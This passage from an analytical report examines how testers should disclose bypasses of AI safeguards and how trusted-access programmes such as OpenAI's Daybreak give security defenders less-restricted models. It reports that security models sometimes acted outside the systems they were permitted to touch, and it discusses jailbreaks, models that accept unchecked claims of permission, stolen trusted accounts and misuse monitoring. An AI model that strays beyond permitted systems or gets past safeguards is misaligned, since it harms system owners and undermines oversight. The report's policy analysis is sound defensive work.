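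Secrecy after the report causes a different problem when several companies' models share a weakness. Suppose the bypass works on five providers' models and the same numbers apply to each. If the tester tells one provider and a secrecy clause prevents her from telling the rest, exposure is 224 + 4 × 2,880 = 11,744. If she tells all five privately, it is 1,120. If she publishes, it is 17,500. Private disclosure to all five, the best outcome here, requires the confidential sharing between companies that Longpre's group proposed in 2025. Secrecy clauses usually protect one company from publicity and its users from copycats, but no users benefit when other providers with the same weakness aren't told.

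Once the provider of a hosted model has fixed a bypass, publishing the details adds little risk, unless slightly altered versions of the bypass still work. A secrecy clause that continues after a lasting fix is therefore hard to justify on safety grounds.

### When no repair is possible

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who studied AI governance at Oxford, argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that AI researchers had borrowed too much from the debate on software flaws. Publication helps defenders if they can use the information to protect themselves, and software makers can often write a repair and send it to users easily. Misuse of AI may exploit weaknesses that no update can fix, such as a bank customer's tendency to believe a convincing imitation of a relative's voice. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that researchers have to weigh, case by case, factors such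 as whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, and whether an effective defence exists.

Bypasses of hosted models resemble software flaws more than most misuse of AI does, because a provider can change the model for everybody. But Zou and colleagues doubted that companies could fix the weakness behind the attacks in their paper, even if they blocked the particular examples it gave. The developer of an open-weight model can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

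If the bypass is not repaired, it stays usable for the same number of days whether the tester stays silent, reports it privately or publishes it, so the model's result depends only on how many people can use it. Over a year, silence and a private report both lead to 0.8 × 20 × 365 = 5,840 user-days, while publication leads to 182,500, about 31 times as many. Publication helped in the earlier example only because it led to a fast repair, so it has no benefit here.

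Publication might still bring a general defence sooner, because more researchers would work on the problem. If the bypass would otherwise remain in use for three years, keeping it secret would cause 17,520 user-days of exposure, and publication would cause less only if a working defence were in place within about 35 days. That is little time to do the research, check it and build it into a product, and a defence built into the next generation of models doesn't protect the copies already in circulation. If a much more capable model is due in a few years, however, researchers might accept some harm from today's weaker models to learn how to protect it.

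A tester can also publish part of what she knows. The UK AI Security Institute reported how many hours its staff needed to bypass various models' safeguards but did not publish working methods. Customers and governments can use such figures to decide how far to trust a guardrail, while attackers learn only that a bypass exists. Other researchers can't check the result without the method, so they have to rely on the tester's reputation or on a second team with confidential access. This works much better for a government institute than for an unknown graduate student, who may need to publish her evidence to be believed.

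For open-weight models, privately reporting a flaw is most useful before release, when the developer can still retrain the model or decide not to publish it. Safe harbours that cover only products already on the market do not protect testing at that stage. Testers would also need access to the model before release, which they now get mainly by invitation from the developer.

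## What the asymmetry implies for guardrail design

Attackers will sometimes find a bypass before anyone reports it, however well testers and providers cooperate. Each part of the claim that attackers outpace defenders supports a different guardrail design, so how a provider should prepare depends on which parts it accepts.

| If this part of the claim is true | The design that follows |
|---|---|
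| Attackers find bypasses first | Pay specialists to attack the guardrails before release, and plan for some failures |
| Attackers share bypasses and accounts | Read the places where they share them, warn other providers, and make closed accounts hard to replace |
| Rules and refusals hold defenders back | Verify security workers and refuse them less often, and promise not to ban testers |
| Bypasses last long enough to use | Cut off suspicious accounts within hours and repair quickly |
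| Bypasses add to the harm attackers can do | Put the strictest guardrails where attackers have no good substitute |

People with different views of the claim can agree on much of this, since nobody favours slow repairs. They disagree more about what ordinary users should get. Suppose a user asks for code that demonstrates a known software flaw. Someone who expects attackers to get past any guardrail would keep the strongest models away from the public. Someone who trusts the provider's monitoring would let the model answer more of these requests and have the provider watch what the account does next. Someone who thinks guardrails mainly hinder defenders would let the model answer, because an open-weight model would too.

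The right choice also depends on the subject, because a strict filter on software flaws blocks far more legitimate users than one on nerve agents.

### Why the text of a request is not enough

A filter that reads only text has to treat identical requests the same way. Suppose 1,000 people ask for the same demonstration code, of whom 100 are attackers and 900 are defenders. Whether the filter refuses everyone or a random half, it turns away nine defenders for every attacker it stops. More training can't improve that ratio, because nothing in the text separates the two groups.

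Real requests vary in wording, so filters do somewhat better than this. But attackers can imitate defenders, most easily by claiming to have permission. When Cisco Talos studied prompt logs that attackers had accidentally exposed online, it found that models usually accepted unchecked claims of authorisation, according to IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*

People who leave their logs exposed may be less careful than most attackers, so the sample may not be typical. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that these attackers, who had all levels of skill, mostly used closed models. That fits poorly with Talos's argument that attackers can do without hosted models. However, the logs included histories from Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which people mostly use with closed models, so the sample would have leaned toward closed models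 anyway.

The students in Scale's study saw the opposite: models refused them more often when they mentioned permission. Neither response makes much sense, because a typed claim is weak evidence about the person typing it. If one in 100 people who ask for attack code is malicious, and attackers and defenders are equally likely to claim permission, then one in 100 of those who claim it is still malicious.

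A credential that the provider has checked is much more informative. Suppose 60 percent of defenders have one and 1 percent of attackers have stolen or faked one. Then only about one in 5,900 requests with a credential is malicious. If 10 percent of attackers manage to get one, about one in 600 is malicious. Among requests without a credential, the malicious share rises to about 2.4 percent. That would justify somewhat stricter treatment, but the 40 percent of defenders without a credential would face it too.

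The provider therefore has to verify authorisation outside the conversation, much as Campbell proposed. It needs to know which systems the person may test as well as who the person is, because an employee of a genuine security company can still attack a system without its owner's consent.

### Three ways to favour defenders

Policy researchers use the term "differential access" for arrangements that let defenders benefit more from a capable model than attackers do. A provider that follows this approach considers both how attackers could misuse an ability and which defenders could use it safely.

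The most open option is to release a tool to everyone and encourage defenders to adopt it, perhaps with subsidies or help from service companies. This suits weaker models, especially when open-weight models can already do the same work. But attackers get the tool too, and the provider has little oversight of how people use it.

A more cautious provider can offer access in tiers. The maker of an operating system might get a model with very few guardrails. A small security company might get help writing code that demonstrates a flaw, but not a plan for attacking a named target. Everyone else would get the public version. Checking who qualifies takes time and staff, and may slow down legitimate defenders. Badly drawn tiers also widen the gap between organisations that can manage the application process and those that can't.

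The most restrictive option gives only a few defenders access to a model. It suits models that could give a small criminal group the hacking ability of a state. The danger is that a hostile state builds or steals a similar model while most defenders have never used one. Water utilities, schools and clinics are especially likely to lack access, although attackers often target them and they have little money for security.

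One way to limit that damage is to give access to defenders whose work protects others. A water utility without security staff can do little with a model that finds software flaws, but the company that wrote its control software can use the model to find and repair flaws for every utility that installs the fix. A provider or government could also keep the model to itself and run simulated attacks for organisations that ask. Those organisations would receive a list of weaknesses without having an account that somebody could steal, but they would still need people to fix those weaknesses.

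The choice between these options depends on how capable the model is. The UK AI Security Institute's scale for hacking ability runs from zero, for no skill, to six, for the skill of a well-resourced state. Advocates of differential access suggest judging a model by its strongest area, so a model that scores two at some tasks and five at others would face the restrictions for a five.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

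OpenAI started a managed scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. By spring OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Hackread's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber to Boost Defensive Cybersecurity Capabilities*. In June OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* described three levels of access: the standard model, the same model with more precise guardrails for verified users, and a specialised model for authorised attack testing.

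The scheme became part of a larger programme, Daybreak, which gained two tiers in August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders, for tasks such as analysing malicious code, responding to intrusions and checking fixes. Daybreak Red provides models that OpenAI trained specifically for security work, including finding unknown flaws and showing how to exploit them.

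By the end of November OpenAI had made access depend on the model as well as the tier:

| Access | Who can apply | Models that refuse less |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses and other large organisations | The Blue models, GPT-6 Astra, the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models, and GPT-5.6 Cyber |
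| GPT-6 Cyber | Red customers with a separate approval | GPT-6 Cyber |

In August OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals, but by late November individuals could apply only for Blue. Reviewers consider an applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk, and how much the applicant could strengthen security for others. Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. This does not protect testers who study OpenAI's guardrails, so they would still need a safe harbour.

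Blue removes the separate filters that OpenAI puts around its models, but not the refusals the models learned in training. OpenAI measured how often its models answered requests for advanced attack work, such as combining several flaws or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 percent of these requests with its standard guardrails and 2.0 percent with Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3 percent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Red, 95.0 percent.

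OpenAI produced these figures on its own test, and they measure whether a model answered, not how good the answer was. They still show that Blue makes almost no difference for this kind of work. OpenAI gave no similar figure for the everyday tasks Blue is meant for, so it's hard to tell how much Blue would have helped the students in Scale's study.

Users accept more checks in return for fewer refusals. OpenAI verifies their identity, monitors their use and asks them to make legal declarations about their work. Since 1 September it has required individual Daybreak users to sign in with hardware security keys, small devices that make a stolen password much less useful. The company's April plan also let it restrict or revoke access after misuse, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026).

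### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for authorised security research, to selected Red customers. The company rates the model's hacking ability "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. Early users included security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

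Nearly all the published results come from OpenAI. The table combines figures from International Business Times and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

| OpenAI's test | Comparison model | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym score | GPT-5.6 Cyber: 32.1% | 48.5% |
| Weaknesses found in web applications | GPT-6 Astra: 32% | 40.3% |
| Linux kernel flaws turned into working attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 166 | 948 |
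| Remote attack tasks completed | GPT-6 Astra with Blue: 0% | 95% |
| Runs that strayed outside the permitted systems | GPT-5.6 Cyber: 5.51% | 0.07% |

GPT-6 Astra with Blue scored zero because it refused every task, so the score doesn't measure its ability. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, which implies that the test had about 20.

The last row is OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI included a simulated version of that incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026). If 0.07 percent of the model's runs go outside the permitted systems, a security team that ran it 1,000 times would have about an even chance of at least one such run. With the older model, the team would have an even chance by the thirteenth run. OpenAI found no such runs when it also gave GPT-6 Cyber its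 usual safety instructions.

Reports differ on how many of the flaws are fixed. CyberScoop wrote that owners had patched all of them. ETV Bharat reported that OpenAI had sent 304 critical findings to software maintainers with proposed repairs and that work on other fixes was continuing. ETV Bharat's account seems more likely, given the number of flaws.

The Linux search cost $1.2 million, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. That is about $1,270 per working attack. A large software company could easily afford the search, but so could a well-funded criminal group, which is a good reason for OpenAI to restrict the model.

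For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also checks whether the model's actions match the user's permissions and, by default, accepts software requests only from approved networks. It blocks some requests that could severely damage essential services. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, tested the model in a mock power plant, where it found two previously unknown flaws in engineering software. OpenAI refined its guardrails after those tests.

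Monitoring is difficult when customers don't want OpenAI to keep their data, and security teams often have good reason to refuse. OpenAI developed Private Safety Processing for these customers. Automated systems look for suspicious patterns across related requests and send OpenAI a short signal about the type of activity, without showing its staff the text. Customers can then investigate the alert and appeal, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber customers must set this up if they don't let OpenAI keep any data. The system depends on customers being honest, because OpenAI relies on them for details that would show whether an alert was a mistake.

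### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose a more restrictive approach. It launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 (Eclipse Foundation, *Frontier AI and the next phase of software vulnerability defence*, 2026). The programme gives vetted users abilities that Anthropic's public models may block. The company said it didn't plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*.

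A programme this small has fewer accounts to check and watch, but its users depend heavily on one company and one government, as the June export controls on Mythos 5 showed. In September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 but didn't yet have the newest version of Mythos, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*.

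### What European defenders found

The best outside evidence on these programmes comes from ENISA and CERT-EU, the emergency response team for EU institutions. They reviewed 27 software projects with several leading models, including OpenAI models accessed through Daybreak. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws they found and confirmed 95 percent (about 84) as genuine, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

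These judgements came from software maintainers, so they are more independent than OpenAI's test scores, although OpenAI chose to publicise them. A 95 percent confirmation rate means maintainers wasted little time on false reports, but it covers only the reports they assessed and doesn't show how many flaws the models missed. The review also didn't compare trusted access with the public versions, so the result can't show how much the looser guardrails contributed.

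ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have fixes. The worst, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, could have let an attacker take over accounts in a program for tracking software flaws. Poland's national response team found six flaws in MikroTik's router software, tested them on real devices and confirmed that the company's fixes prevented the attacks it had observed.

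ENISA, an EU agency, had to negotiate with OpenAI for months before it got access in July, according to Clubic. A small company with no contacts at OpenAI may well have found the process harder, although the product now has a standard application form.

### Complaints about the tiers

Some security researchers say that the limits on Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to a TechCrunch report cited by The Vanguard USA. OpenAI's tests support this complaint for attack work, which Blue users can hardly do. The complaint is weaker for reading logs or analysing hostile code, because Blue removes the separate filters for those tasks and its models are probably better than most open-weight ones. But Blue users face the public guardrails on GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, unless their organisation also has Red.

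Others consider the division sensible. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio calling it "a good first step". Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models before the tiers existed, so even a modest reduction in refusals may have been welcome.

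Monitoring caused a separate dispute. In late October OpenAI told members that it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models, including to help strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse", even if they had opted out of sharing. Researchers feared that OpenAI would train competing products on their work. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told CyberScoop that users could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

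The dispute shows how a trusted access program can drive away the researchers most important to it. A researcher who has found a valuable unknown flaw has good reason to keep it from other companies. If she doesn't trust the provider with it, she may use an open-weight model instead, and the provider then loses a customer and can no longer see her work.

### Stolen and falsely verified accounts

An attacker with a trusted account doesn't need a bypass, because the provider has already removed most of the obstacles. These accounts are therefore worth more to criminals than ordinary ones. If a programme has 5,000 approved users and attackers gain one account in 500 each year through theft or deception, ten attackers a year get a model that refuses very little. They are few, but they may include some of the most capable attackers, since those have the most to gain from the effort.

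Hardware keys make it harder to steal an account but don't stop someone who lied on the application or an employee who turns to crime. Limiting access to approved networks helps against an outsider with a stolen access key, but helps much less after a break-in, when the intruder may be working from inside an approved network. If intruders stole a Daybreak customer's passwords and access keys, as happened at Hugging Face, the stolen keys might include the one for the customer's own security model.

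Companies that manage security for many clients are another weak point, because one compromised company could expose many clients at once. Under its April plan, OpenAI expected to reach hospitals, schools and water utilities through such companies. TechInformed noted that this shifts some of the responsibility for oversight onto them. Relying on them is probably still the only practical way to help organisations without security staff.

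A provider can reduce the damage from stolen accounts by limiting what each account may do. For example, someone approved to study one company's software has no reason to work on a power plant's control system. If the provider checks the target as well as the user, a thief can do much less. This is also a good reason not to give all approved users the same unrestricted model, even if some find the extra checks irritating.

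### The defender's window

Trusted access gives defenders an advantage only until attackers get similar tools. OpenAI calls this period the "defender's window", and its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes it as a narrowing opportunity to close security gaps before attackers use them. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the Hugging Face incident gave a glimpse of what a typical attacker would be able to do in the coming months.

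More than 150 organisations joined OpenAI's call for collective action. OpenAI wants organisations' leaders to prioritise security and governments to fund organisations that have fallen behind. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an automated system that continuously finds, checks and repairs flaws in the company's own software. The company has also committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months, and invites local governments, operators of essential services, community banks, non-profits and maintainers of open-source software to register.

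One criticism is that OpenAI helped create the danger it warns about. CPO Magazine's *“Limited Window” to Harden Cyber Defense Against AI Requires a Collective Effort* called the company "perhaps most directly responsible" for the change, citing the July incident. OpenAI also gains customers if organisations accept its advice. Both points are reasons to check how long the window is and who can use it, though neither shows that the advice is wrong.

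AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability. In its July recommendations, ENISA expected open-weight models to reach a similar level within 9 to 12 months, according to CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the frontier AI era* (2026). Defenders lose part of that time waiting for access and installing repairs. The table shows how many days remain for finding flaws. The 471 days are the average for hospitals in Guo and colleagues' paper, and the other waiting and repair times are invented for illustration.

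| Defender | Wait for access | Time to install a repair | Days left if the window is 4 months | 7 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large software maker | 2 days | 30 days | 90 | 181 | 333 |
| Public agency | 90 days | 30 days | 2 | 93 | 245 |
| Hospital | 90 days | 471 days | None | None | None |

Faster approval wouldn't help the hospital. It would have to install repairs within a few months, and for that it may need replacement equipment and staff more than access to an AI model. OpenAI's subsidy covers access and lasts six months, well under half the time the average hospital takes to install one repair.

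The window is also less clear-cut than its name suggests, since attackers already exploit flaws quickly. Among flaws with confirmed attacks in the first half of 2026, the median time from announcement to first attack was 80 days, down from 120, according to figures from the security company VulnCheck in The Decoder's *AI finds plenty of security flaws*. About 23 percent were attacked on or before the day they were announced. Installing fixes quickly can't prevent those attacks, but finding the flaws first can, which is the best argument for giving software makers early access.

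### Planning for bypasses that work

A provider that expects some bypasses to succeed can decide in advance how to respond in the first few hours. Automatic systems could suspend an account that seems to be running an attack, and a person would review the suspension afterwards. This will sometimes lock out a defender during an emergency, so verified organisations need a quick way to appeal. A thief could try to appeal too, so the provider should call back a contact whom the organisation named when it applied.

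Providers should also publish how often their guardrails wrongly refuse defenders, alongside how often they answer attackers. Suppose guardrail A answers 2 percent of attackers' requests and refuses 12 percent of defenders' requests, while guardrail B answers 4 percent and refuses 3 percent. If a company published only the rate of answering attackers, A would look twice as good. If 100 of 10,000 requests came from attackers and the rest from defenders, A would refuse two more attackers' requests than B, and 891 more defenders' requests. That might be a good trade if the attackers want a biological weapon, but a bad one if they want code they could get from an open-weight model.

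Neither OpenAI's completion rates nor Anthropic's test of Fable shows how guardrails treat defenders and attackers who ask for the same thing. A better test would send identical requests from verified and unverified accounts and report both refusal rates for each subject. An outside body such as AISI could choose the requests, which would make it harder for a provider to pick the ones its guardrails handle well.

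Security teams can prepare for refusals too. Unless trusted access works when the team needs it, it can't replace the self-run model that Hugging Face recommended. Approval for Daybreak doesn't reduce refusals until an administrator enables it and the user turns it on for the request. GPT-6 Cyber also rejects requests from networks that aren't on the approved list, which could block a team that has moved to a backup network during a break-in. A practice run with the log from an old incident would reveal such problems. It would also show whether the model can handle a long log full of attack commands, which a short test question wouldn't.

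An intruder who has an organisation's passwords may be able to read its conversations with a hosted model, so even a team with a suitable hosted model may not want to use it. A spare open-weight model on a separate machine avoids this risk, and a small organisation could arrange for a service company to keep one ready.

Fixing the systems that attackers target helps no matter which model the attacker uses. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* warns that AI tools find and exploit flaws too fast for the usual repair cycle, and the Eclipse Foundation wants Europe to treat rapid installation of fixes as essential infrastructure. Finding more flaws could make matters worse if maintainers can't keep up, and many open-source projects have only a few. Anderson's Brian had the same problem when his reports piled up at Microsoft. OpenAI sends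 proposed fixes with its critical reports, but someone still has to check that each fix doesn't break anything.

Attackers exploit only a small share of reported flaws, so maintainers don't have to treat every flaw as equally urgent. A team that can install ten patches this week should probably start with flaws already under attack and systems that anyone on the internet can reach. A hospital with no security staff may benefit more from software that updates itself, or from someone who can disconnect an old, unused machine, than from access to a better AI model.
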